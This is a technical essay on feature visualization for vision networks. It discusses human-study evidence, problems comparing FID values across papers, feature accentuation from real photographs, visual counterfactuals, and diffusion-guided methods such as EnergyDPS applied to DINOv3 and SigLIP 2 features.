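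They tried not to give InceptionV1 an advantage. The standard settings for diversity and number of steps worked poorly on other models, and sometimes two units in the same layer needed different settings. They therefore searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the synthesized images activate a unit as strongly as the photograph that activated it most. Synthesized images were more helpful for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs.

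Participants also understood the units less well than their scores suggest. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most activating test photographs with ones at about the 99th percentile of activation. Participants who had seen synthesized images fell close to chance, and those who had seen photographs also did much worse. About 12,800 photographs in ImageNet's training set are above the 99th percentile, roughly as many as ten classes contain. Synthesized images and photographs therefore both seem to explain a unit's most extreme responses much better than its ordinary strong ones.

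Participants in these studies saw images made with the 2017 method or close variants of it, so newer methods may help more. In the studies of MACO and VITAL, people did better with those methods than with the Fourier method, though only slightly better with VITAL. Neither study compared synthesized images with top-activating photographs.

### Images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that it has uses besides prediction. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* notes that photographs often leave the cause of an activation ambiguous, and synthesized images can then suggest hypotheses about it. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, whose results favour photographs, gives the example of a feather unit whose top-activating photographs would mostly show whole birds.

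A synthesized image could also expose a spurious feature. If a "bird" unit's synthesized image consists mainly of branches, a researcher has reason to check whether branches alone activate the unit. The possible role of branches would be hard to notice from top-activating photographs, because the birds in them seem to explain the activation.

The covered-photograph study found no sign that people benefit from this, but its participants made quick choices between two options. Researchers who use visualizations to find hypotheses can spend longer on each unit and run follow-up tests. In the feather example, they could measure the unit's activation for a feather boa, a plucked chicken and a bird with its feathers covered. They would then lose some time to a wrong visualization but would not necessarily reach a wrong conclusion.

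Geirhos and colleagues similarly consider feature visualization useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining it with photographs and other methods. This seems right given the evidence so far. The experiments undermine the claim that a synthesized image is enough to show what a unit does, but they didn't measure how often such images lead researchers to discoveries they would otherwise have missed.

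### Why FID values from different papers don't compare

Realism is the easiest of the four properties to quantify, and papers often report the FID. For MACO images, Fel and colleagues report an FID of 312.66 on ResNet50V2, and *VITAL* reports 360.74 on ResNet50. The two tests studied different networks, used different image widths (512 and 224 pixels), and computed the FID with features from different networks, so the higher score in the later test doesn't show that MACO's images were less realistic.

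The choice of feature network alone can more than double the FID, as it did for the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made for ViT-L-16. FID has no natural unit. Doubling every feature would quadruple the FID, because it would quadruple the covariances and the squared distance between the means.

The FID also depends on the number of images. With 500 images and 2,048 features, the estimated covariance matrix has no variance in at least 1,549 directions, because 500 points can vary in at most 499. This raises the FID, as a lack of variety would, even if the images come from the same distribution as the photographs. The choice of reference photographs and the resizing method can also change the FID.

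FID values can differ even within one paper. Fel and colleagues report an FID of 230.68 for full MACO on FlexiViT in their main comparison and 211.0 in the experiment that removes parts of the method. The difference of about 20 is as large as MACO's lead over the Fourier method in the main comparison. FID values are therefore meaningful only for ranking methods within a single experiment that uses the same units, number of images, resolution, references and feature network.

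Differences in activation also complicate the ranking, because pushing an activation higher often makes the image less natural. Zhou and colleagues argue for comparing methods at the same average activation. Otherwise, one can't tell whether a method stays closer to natural images or just activates the unit less. They illustrate such a comparison with an artificial two-dimensional distribution instead of real images. At an average activation of 7, keeping only points above a threshold, as a search for top-activating images does, gave a distribution 0.62 away from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighting points more heavily the higher their activation, without a cut-off, gave the same average at a distance of 0.51.

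FID does not measure faithfulness, even when it is perfectly controlled. Swapping the images for "shark" and "teapot" would leave the set as a whole, and therefore its FID, unchanged. Accuracy scores from studies with people depend heavily on the task and the test photographs, and ranged from near chance to 82 per cent for images made with the 2017 recipe.

### Measurements on vision transformers

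Very few range or path measurements exist for optimized images on ViTs, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The largest study with human participants, by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, has none because it tested ViTs only with photographs. The usual optimization method did not produce coherent images for feed-forward neurons, and the researchers objected to the large amount of noise in the method of Ghiasi and colleagues. They argued that the noise turns the optimization into a random search, and found that the images became unintelligible when they reduced or removed it.

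This objection is only partly convincing, because the method still follows the gradient and the noise has a legitimate purpose. But the dependence on noise is a good reason to check the result. One could pass each finished image through the ViT without noise and compare the neuron's activation with its range on natural images.

The closest recent measurement of activation range comes from *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which optimized images through V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer ViT trained on video, and a second model that predicts brain activity from V-JEPA 2's features. For a brain region that responds to faces, the optimized greyscale image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A single photograph doesn't establish the natural maximum, and another face might score much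 higher. The target was also a predicted brain response, not a unit of the ViT.

Their colour version again shows how little the activation reveals about an image. Its activation was 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale version's, but it had high-frequency patterns over the face that the greyscale one lacked.

The closest result on path similarity concerns attribution maps. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized such maps for DeiT-Small, a ViT, and compared the activations they produced in the final block with those produced by the original photograph. The cosine similarity was 0.826 with unconstrained optimization and 0.918 with constrained optimization. Unconstrained optimization could also make an entirely black input produce the target class 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for constrained optimization. An optimizer can evidently get the desired output from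 a ViT even when the input has no relevant content, but these experiments did not visualize units.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses the sequence of a model's representations across its layers to detect unfamiliar inputs. It found that this sequence provides information beyond the final representation, although the benefit depends on the architecture. The same approach could test whether a synthesized image's representations change across a ViT's layers as those of natural images do.

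Measuring path similarity on ViTs is computationally feasible. A feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16 has 196 × 3,072 = 602,112 values for the patch tokens, fewer than InceptionV1's largest layer, and there are only 12 such layers to compare. The feed-forward layers would be a better choice than the residual stream, where skip connections already make neighbouring layers similar.

A study with human participants should mark the patch in each photograph where the feature is most active, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did, because it is hard to tell from a whole photograph what activates an early ViT feature.

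## Feature accentuation: starting from a real photograph

An image optimized from noise shows what can activate a unit in general, but not why the unit responded to one particular photograph, which is usually what we need to know when a model has made a mistake. For example, a photograph of an iguana activates several class logits in InceptionV1. A heatmap for each logit shows which areas matter, but not what the network detected there. An ordinary visualization of each class shows a typical example, which is hard to relate to the iguana. In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin, Fel and colleagues start the optimization from the photograph itself, called the seed image, and exaggerate whatever in it activates the unit.

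Earlier attempts to optimize photographs with ordinary networks tended to fail in one of two ways. When the optimization was unconstrained, hallucinated objects spread over the whole picture, as in Google's DeepDream images from 2015. When the image had to stay close to the photograph, it became an adversarial example that looked unchanged. Researchers had avoided both problems only by using an adversarially robust model or an image generator.

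### The loss

Let *x*₀ be the seed image and *h(x)* the activations in an early layer. In the notation of the 2017 recipe, accentuation solves

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\big\|\,\Big], \qquad x = F^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

The search starts from the photograph's own frequencies instead of random ones. Each step takes 16 random crops of the current image, adds slight noise, and applies the same crops and noise to the original photograph. The penalty is therefore zero at the start and afterwards measures only the optimizer's changes. If the crops differed, the penalty would be large even for an unaltered photograph, because each edge would be in a different place.

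The weight λ sets how much activation a change must add, per unit of distance in the early layer, to be worthwhile. If the most efficient edit raises the activation by 3 for every 10 units it moves the early layer, it improves the objective when λ is below 0.3 and worsens it when λ is higher. Because the distance isn't squared, this holds even for very faint versions of the edit, so the image should hardly change when λ is above 0.3. A squared distance would always allow at least a small change.

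Hamblin and colleagues observed that with a very small λ the image changed as much as it did with no penalty, and with a very large λ it was indistinguishable from the seed. To find the useful range in between, they accentuated 50 random photographs with InceptionV1 and with VGG11, at values of λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. The useful range differed between the networks but much less between photographs, so a researcher can usually set λ once per model and layer.

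The step size also matters, because a learning rate that works when starting from noise can push the image far from the photograph in the first few steps, and it never returns. For class logits, the researchers used 100 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

### Where to measure the distance

Keeping the image close to the photograph by penalizing the distance in pixel values produced faint patterns across the whole image, including the background.

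Hamblin and colleagues explain this with stripes. One plain grey image might have brightness 0.50, another 0.52, and a third image might have stripes that alternate between the two values. Over *n* pixels, the plain images are 0.02√*n* apart, but the striped one is only about 0.014√*n* from either. By pixel distance, the stripes are a smaller change than a slight brightening of the whole image. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels gives the opposite result, because it outputs zero for both plain images and 0.02 at every border between stripes. The early layers of a convolutional network contain many such edge detectors, so a penalty there discourages faint patterns that a pixel penalty barely affects.

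A penalty in a late layer fails for a different reason. By that point the network has discarded much of the photograph's detail, so the optimizer can distort that detail without increasing the penalty much, and new objects appear across the image. A penalty in an early or intermediate layer mostly strengthened details already in the photograph. The researchers chose the layer mixed3a for InceptionV1 and, for other networks, the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through.

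### The iguana and the school bus

A change under accentuation does not reliably show that the feature was present in the original photograph. Accentuation may greatly change a photograph unrelated to the feature, and it leaves a photograph unchanged if it already shows the feature perfectly.

Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this by accentuating the iguana photograph towards the logits it inhibits most, one of which is "school bus". The optimizer added bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original photograph. Someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that the network had detected bus-like features there.

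They therefore add a mask based on an attribution map. Most such maps scale their values within a single photograph, so the highest value always looks important, however small it is. The mask instead uses attributions for the same unit across a large set of photographs. With *P*₁ and *P*₂ for two chosen percentiles of that set, an area with attribution *u* has the opacity

$$m(u) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{u - P_1}{P_2 - P_1}\right)\right)$$

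Suppose *P*₁ is 2 and *P*₂ is 6, and the highest school-bus attribution in the iguana photograph is 0.5. The opacity is then zero everywhere, and the mask hides all the bus features. Scaling the attributions within the photograph would have shown the area with the highest attribution at full strength. In a close-up of a bus with attributions of 8 throughout, the whole picture remains visible.

The mask's quality depends on the attribution map. Hamblin and colleagues used Grad-CAM for their misclassified photographs and a channel's own activation map for units inside the network. Neither method carries over easily to a ViT, because Grad-CAM has no standard form there and activation maps stop indicating location in the last block. The mask also controls only where changes are visible, so the optimizer can still draw details in those areas that the photograph doesn't contain.

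### Explaining a misclassification

Accentuating a misclassified photograph towards the wrong class can help explain the mistake. In one example, the network classified a barber shop as a truck. In the accentuated image, the folds of a curtain became the side of a truck, which suggests that the curtain caused the error. In another example, the network classified an archery scene as a chainsaw, apparently because the arrows' orange tips looked like a handle and their grey shafts looked like a blade.

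These explanations are plausible and much more specific than a heatmap, which could only have marked the curtain. But optimizing the image toward "truck" has to add truck features somewhere, and a large ridged surface is easy to turn into a truck whether or not it caused the original error. One could test this by smoothing the folds in the original photograph and measuring the truck logit. If the curtain caused the error, the logit should fall more than it does after a similar edit elsewhere in the shop.

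Hamblin and colleagues tested whether the images depend on what the network has learned. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards its four highest logits while randomizing the weights of more and more layers. The intact network changed the photograph towards each bird class. With some layers randomized, the changes became arbitrary. With more layers randomized, the penalty dominated and the photograph stayed the same. The method therefore does more than sharpen whatever is prominent in the photograph, unlike several attribution methods that have failed the same test.

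### More typical than a photograph

Accentuated images did very well on path similarity, the layer-by-layer correlation between the activations that two images produce. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated 1,751 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, each towards its own class, and compared each result with photographs of that class other than the one it started from. Ordinary visualizations had low correlations in most layers. Accentuated images correlated with the photographs more than the photographs did with one another, and the researchers call them "super-natural".

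A large λ kept the activations in early layers close to those of natural images but lowered the scores in later layers. With no penalty, the activations drifted towards those of an ordinary visualization. Intermediate values of λ gave the best scores.

Exaggeration alone can produce a super-natural score. Suppose 30 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations is common to all photographs of a class, and the rest is particular to each photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.30. If accentuation doubles the common part of one photograph and leaves the rest alone, its correlation with the others rises to

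$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.3 + 0.7}} \approx 0.44$$

The image still has a correlation of 0.94 with its seed, but it has become a caricature, closer to the centre of the class than a real example normally is.

A high score is still better than a low one, because it shows that the optimizer strengthens activations that real members of the class share. But it is less helpful for explaining a single photograph. If the network recognized one iguana by an unusual cue, accentuation might replace that cue with the usual ones. Hamblin and colleagues note that an image can score high without staying faithful to the seed, since it can use pathways that occur in other photographs.

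The comparison with ordinary visualizations also favours accentuation, because accentuation starts from a photograph that already follows a natural path. The experiment covers only correctly classified photographs pushed towards their own class. Measuring the path for the barber shop would be more informative, because there the optimizer has to move towards a class the photograph doesn't belong to.

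### Do accentuated images help people?

Hamblin and colleagues tested accentuation on the case it is meant for, a photograph that activates a unit for no obvious reason. They picked 50 random units from one layer of InceptionV1. For each unit, they found the image crop that activated it most, then chose a target crop that also activated it strongly but differed as much as possible from the first crop in the layer's other activations. Participants had to choose which of two new crops would activate the unit more. Both resembled the target about equally, but only one activated the unit at all.

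Participants who saw no explanation were right 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance level. Those who saw the most activating crop were right 55.9 per cent of the time, and those who saw the accentuated target were right 58.4 per cent of the time. The reported *p*-value is .021. The three groups add up to 293 people, although the appendix gives a total of 298.

The published standard errors are about 5 percentage points, which would make a difference of 2.5 points meaningless. However, they match the standard error for about 98 answers to a single question, since √(0.584 × 0.416 / 98) ≈ 0.05. If every participant judged all 50 units, the error for a group's average would be nearer 0.7 points, and a *p*-value of about .02 would be reasonable. In that case, the difference would probably recur with other people judging the same units, but might not with other units. Participants were most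 accurate with accentuation for 22 units, with the most activating crop for 14, and without an explanation for 17, including a few apparent ties. If explanations reliably helped, the group without one should rarely be the most accurate.

The benefit of accentuation over the most activating crop is small, about one extra correct answer in 40. Low scores are understandable because the task was difficult, but it was also designed around cases where the most activating crop is a poor guide. Participants saw only one such crop, whereas Borowski and colleagues showed nine strongly activating images. Comparing accentuation with nine crops, or with the target and a heatmap, would be a harder test.

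### Transformers and CLIP

All the experiments above used InceptionV1, except that the choice of λ also involved VGG11. An appendix shows further examples from AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. All five networks are fairly shallow convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and none is a transformer or a CLIP model. The 2017 recipe also already worked on InceptionV1. *Feature Accentuation* therefore doesn't show that starting from a photograph solves the problem with ViTs. Later work on larger models hasn't tested this either, as neither *VITAL* nor Zhou and colleagues included accentuation in their comparisons.

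In ViT-B/16, the quarter-depth rule would put the penalty around the third block. It is uncertain whether a penalty there would suppress faint patterns, because the argument about stripes relies on early layers that respond strongly to edges. The patch grid could also leave its own pattern.

In a related experiment without such a penalty, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*) altered photographs to change the response that a model predicts for a region of the human brain. They changed the predicted response by the same amount in every model and let the size of the alteration vary. With an adversarially robust ResNet-50, raising the prediction for a face-selective region made the picture more face-like. With CLIP's ordinary ResNet-50 and BLIP2, another vision-language model, the alteration needed was so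 small that the photograph looked the same, as is typical of adversarial examples. It is not yet known whether an early-layer penalty and random crops would prevent this in CLIP.

### Accentuated photographs and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have been the main users of accentuation since 2024. They use linear regression to predict the response of a neuron or brain region from a network's activations. The regression weights define a direction in the network's activation space, and accentuation can target this direction just as it can target a unit.

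Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, used feature accentuation with an AlexNet and brain scans of people looking at photographs. Accentuating one indoor scene towards a face-selective region exaggerated the faces, while accentuating it towards a scene-selective region erased the people and emphasized the walls. They only predicted the responses to the new images and did not show them to anyone in a scanner.

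*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested feature accentuation using neural recordings from monkeys. The researchers fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one to neural responses to 800 photographs. The two models predicted responses to other photographs about equally well. For five recording sites, the researchers used each model to accentuate ten photographs to 11 target levels each, from suppressed to enhanced, and showed the resulting images to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308.

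Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of this experiment, with recordings from five macaques and images from ten networks, including ordinary and adversarially trained ViTs. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet and ViT controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 for some channels. These images emphasized shapes, while those from the other models emphasized textures. This is the best evidence so far that accentuation can produce meaningful images from a ViT, but it supports the method mainly for adversarially trained ViTs. The abstract doesn't give separate figures for each network.

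Accentuation can correctly show which features a network uses even when the accentuated images control a neuron only weakly. For example, the standard ResNet-50 may use fur-like texture to predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of a face. Accentuation would then correctly emphasize the texture, and control would be weak because the neuron responds to something else.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but control them badly. For example, suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which has a variance of 100 across photographs, while a fine feature has a variance of 0.01. If a regression gives the coarse feature the correct weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine one a weight of 5, the error adds only 5² × 0.01 = 0.25 to the variance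 of its predictions, which is hard to notice. But an optimizer that moves one unit in the direction of the weights (1, 5) mostly changes the fine feature. The model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by √26 ≈ 5.1, but it rises by only about 0.2.

Wang and colleagues report that models that fail at control tend to add high-frequency patterns. As the theory implies, some of these models can still predict which images from *other* models will drive a neuron, because those images contain little of this fine detail. The same reasoning applies to a ViT that hardly depends on fine detail in photographs but still fills an optimized image with it.

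### Visual counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual is a slightly altered photograph that the model assigns to a different class. It shows what would have to change for the barber shop to count as a truck, whereas accentuation is meant to show what in the photograph already looks like a truck. In practice the two kinds of image can be very similar, and Hamblin and colleagues present their accentuated images as the first good counterfactuals made from non-robust networks without an image generator.

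Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a generator, Stable Diffusion, and can therefore explain any differentiable image classifier. They adjust the generator's starting noise and text conditioning instead of the pixels. In simplified form, with *S* equal to 1 on the main object and 0 on the background, they maximize

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \beta\,\big\|(1-S)\odot(x - x_0)\big\|_2^2$$

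The penalty lets the object change freely but keeps the background in place. In the paper's user study, participants preferred these counterfactuals in 59.5 per cent of cases and those of an earlier method, which needs a robust classifier, in 18.1 per cent.

Augustin and colleagues also reverse the mask so that only the background can change, then raise or lower a single neuron's activation. For a ResNet50 neuron linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. In a stricter test, they started from a photograph of a fireboat and maximized a component linked to "great white shark". Only the surface of the water changed noticeably, but the classifier now classified the image as a shark. This is stronger evidence of a spurious feature than a picture of a shark surrounded by water, since the new image contains no shark.

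Newer methods also use diffusion models to keep images realistic. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, use an attribution map to choose the region to edit, then combine the classifier's gradient with a diffusion model, so they don't need a robust classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the diffusion model keeps the image plausible and a guidance term moves it towards the target class.

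DiG-IN explains mistakes by a CLIP ViT-B/16, which gives it one clear advantage over the published work on accentuation. This model labels 14 per cent of ImageNet's viaduct photographs "steel arch bridge". When Augustin and colleagues altered such photographs until CLIP recognized a viaduct, the shape of the arches changed, so they suggest that CLIP uses that shape to tell the two classes apart. However, their method replaces the original class name in the generator's prompt with the new one before CLIP influences the image, so the new arches may partly reflect how Stable Diffusion draws viaducts. Changing only the shape of the arches in a photograph would show how much that shape matters to CLIP.

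## Showing DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 features with image generators and decoders

DINOv3's features have no class names, so people can judge a picture of a feature only by what they see in it. Two methods from 2026 make these pictures easier to read by adding a second model trained to produce realistic images. EnergyDPS guides an image generator towards pictures that activate a chosen feature. RecSAEI changes a feature in the encoder's representation of a photograph and decodes the result into a new picture. Both mainly target SAE features rather than raw neurons. With both methods, it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the added model.

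### Reweighting natural images

Zhou and colleagues, who developed EnergyDPS, describe a visualization as a probability distribution over images, partly because the single best image can be very untypical. They start from the distribution of natural images, *p*, and look for a new distribution *q* whose images have an average activation of at least *m*. Among all the distributions that meet this requirement, they want the one closest to *p*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

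$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

which is zero when *q* and *p* are equal and grows as *q* favours images that are rare in *p*. The solution multiplies the probability of each image by an exponential of its activation *a(x)*:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

To see why, substitute this formula into the definition of the divergence. For any distribution *q*,

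$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \text{KL}(q\|q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[a] - \log Z$$

We choose β so that the average activation under *q*_β is exactly *m*. If natural images already reach *m* on average, β is zero and the distribution doesn't change. Every distribution that meets the requirement has an average activation of at least *m*, so the last two terms sum to at least β*m* − log *Z*. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *q*_β. So no other distribution can reach the required activation and stay as close to natural images.

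Suppose there are only three natural images, and the feature responds to wings. With β = log 6 ≈ 1.79, each unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by six:

| Image | Natural probability | Activation | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Bird in the distance | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Close-up of a wing | 0.04 | 2 | 0.04 × 36 = 1.44 | 0.45 |

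Dividing the weights by their sum, 3.2, gives the new probabilities. The average activation rises from 0.24 to 1.2, at a divergence of 0.99. A search for images above a threshold would discard the field and keep the other two images in their natural proportions, 0.8 and 0.2. This also gives an average of 1.2, but the divergence is 1.61. Always choosing the wing, as activation maximization would, gives an average of 2 and a divergence of 3.22.

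### Guiding a diffusion model

Nobody can list all natural images with their probabilities, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as a substitute for *p*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each step it also estimates what the finished image will look like. EnergyDPS runs this estimate through the network under study, computes the gradient of the feature's activation, and adds it to the result of the ordinary step:

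$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\,a(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here *x_i* is the current noisy image, *x′*ᵢ₋₁ is the slightly cleaner image that the diffusion model would produce on its own, *x̂*₀ is the estimate of the finished image, and ζ*ᵢ* is a step size. Using the estimate makes sense because DINOv3 learned from photographs, so its activations on a half-denoised image would mean little. Different starting noise produces different images, which together show some of the feature's range. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) had used this kind of guidance to generate images for regions of the human brain.

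Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion process with the right guidance samples exactly from *q*_β. That guidance depends on how the reweighting changes the distribution at every noise level, which is unknown. Another model could learn to estimate the guidance, but it would need retraining for every feature and every β. EnergyDPS instead approximates the guidance with the gradient at the estimated image, which takes less computation. It also switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, and the formula for *q*_β has no such cap. The proof therefore motivates EnergyDPS but doesn't guarantee that its images follow *q*_β.

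### Searching over prompts

An earlier method, DiffExplainer, changes only the text prompt of an image generator. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, replaced some of the prompt's words with adjustable vectors and optimized these so that the resulting images activate a chosen unit:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,a(G(z,t))\,\big]$$

*G* is the generator, *z* its random starting noise and *t* the prompt. They drew new noise at every step, because a prompt optimized for one fixed noise pattern works only with that pattern. They could also fix part of the prompt, for instance to "a texture of", to see which textures activate the unit.

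For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, an older convolutional network, the images showed flowers without bees, which suggests that flowers alone count as evidence for a bee. In one study, 100 computer science students rated how closely synthesized images resembled highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, and images from a method that optimizes a photograph directly averaged 2.40. Both scores are for an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which is easier to visualize than most networks. Pennisi and colleagues report that the optimization sometimes gets stuck and gives unclear images, depending on the starting seed.

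Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are too restrictive for features inside a network. The identity for the KL divergence shows why. If no prompt produces the distribution *q*_β, then KL(*q*‖*q*_β) is greater than zero for every prompt, and the images must stray further from natural ones to reach the same activation. A class like "bee" probably has a suitable prompt, but a particular curve or mesh texture may not. Adjustable vectors are somewhat less restrictive because they needn't correspond to any word. *DEXTER* (2025), which searches only over real words, reached an activation of 1.4 on one DINOv3 feature, while the other methods reached about 15.

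### The test on 100 DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues tested a network they call "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", but the DINOv3 family that Siméoni and colleagues describe contains only ViTs and ConvNeXts. The layer Zhou's group studied has 768 channels on a 16 × 16 grid for a 256-pixel image, which fits the third stage of ConvNeXt-Large. ConvNeXts are convolutional networks, not ViTs, but according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), Meta trained the DINOv3 ConvNeXts to imitate its largest ViT.

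The features came from an SAE variant with a convolutional encoder. For 100 random features that reach high activations, the researchers made images with EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO. They tuned each method so that its images produced roughly the same activation as the top four ImageNet photographs. The average activations were 16.20, 15.34 and 16.51 respectively, so differences in activation can't explain much of the result.

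Four people and two AI models then looked at four images per feature and method, without knowing the method. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear). The published human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS differ slightly from those that the individual raters' scores give:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
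|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but much of its lead over MACO comes from Person 3, who gave almost all of MACO's images the lowest score. Without this rater, the lead shrinks from 0.86 points to 0.30. The lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent.

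The comparison may not involve the real MACO. The appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimizes pixels directly instead of phases. If that description is accurate, the scores are weak evidence of how well MACO works on DINOv3.

Raters also didn't score the top-activating photographs, so we can't tell from the study whether EnergyDPS images are more informative than photographs found by a simple search. Zhou and colleagues argue that searching is slow, since a full pass through ImageNet takes 4,252 seconds and an EnergyDPS image takes 96. But a single pass can find the top photographs for every feature at once, which takes less than half a second per feature for 10,000 features.

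Two automatic measures of image quality also favoured EnergyDPS, though not equally in all layers. On one of them, QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.72 in layer 5 and MACO scored 0.44, but in layer 25 both scored about 0.43. These measures assess how good an image looks, not what it reveals about the feature.

EnergyDPS can also show what a feature responds to at different levels of activation, which activation maximization normally can't. For one feature, images with low activation showed green surfaces and white lines, as on a tennis court, often without a ball. Images with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably call this a tennis-ball detector and miss its weaker response to the court.

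### What the diffusion model contributes

The formula for *q*_β shows exactly what an ideal version of EnergyDPS would take from the generator. If two images *x* and *y* have the same activation, the exponential factors cancel:

$$\frac{q_\beta(x)}{q_\beta(y)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(y)}$$

When images activate the feature equally, their relative probabilities therefore depend only on the generator. If wings activate a feature equally against any background, and 90 per cent of the generator's winged birds are in the sky, then 90 per cent of the birds in the visualization will be in the sky too. The formula also gives zero probability to anything the generator never produces, so an unnatural pattern won't appear however strongly it activates the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such evidence and favour natural-looking images.

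They also tested how much the generator matters by replacing it with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a narrow generator can distort the result. A more useful measure would be whether people describe a feature the same way when shown images from each generator. If a wing feature still produced something wing-like with the face generator, the wing would be much more likely to come from DINOv3.

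Another experiment compared guided images with the generator's ordinary output, using a distance similar to FID. Two sets of unguided images were 0.32 apart. With guidance, the distance from the unguided images rose to 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17 and to 64.66 at an activation of 16.17. EnergyDPS therefore changes the images considerably and doesn't just reproduce the generator's ordinary output. But this doesn't show that the feature depends on everything that changed, since guidance towards wings would also bring in more sky.

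A comparison with raw neurons is better evidence that the network contributes to the images. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74 per cent of the features scored above 2.5, compared with 28 per cent of the neurons. The same generator produced both sets of images, so it can't account for the difference on its own.

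Another experiment weakens the case for EnergyDPS, although Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a warning against other methods. They added guidance toward images that CLIP matches to a prompt about a great white shark. As they strengthened this guidance, the content of the images changed drastically, while the DINOv3 feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They conclude that an outside objective can dominate a visualization. But the result also means that very different images can activate this feature about equally. Without the prompt, the generator's biases help determine which of these images it produces.

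Pennisi and colleagues raised a similar objection to an older method that uses a generative adversarial network. They argued that its images reflect the generator's training data, because the older method kept producing bees where DiffExplainer produced flowers. Stable Diffusion, the generator in the DiffExplainer tests on DINOv3, was trained on a far broader set of images, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

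Nobody has reported running EnergyDPS on a copy of DINOv3 with random weights as a control. The images would probably still look natural, because the diffusion model would still steer them toward natural images. If raters also found clear shared concepts in them, such concepts would be weak evidence that an EnergyDPS image reflects what DINOv3 has learned.

### Editing a feature and decoding the result

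*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) addresses the problem that two features can be active on the same parts of the same photographs and still represent different things. For example, one might represent whether a bird has spots and the other how dense the spots are, so their top-activating photographs and heatmaps would look almost identical. The paper's method, RecSAEI, shows how a picture changes when a feature becomes weaker or stronger.

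They used the DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 versions of ViT-L/16, so this work does concern vision transformers. Each encoder turns a 256-pixel photograph into 256 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers. An SAE on the second-to-last layer describes these tokens with a dictionary of 16,384 features. To edit feature *k*, the researchers change the token *h_p* of each selected patch *p* to

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

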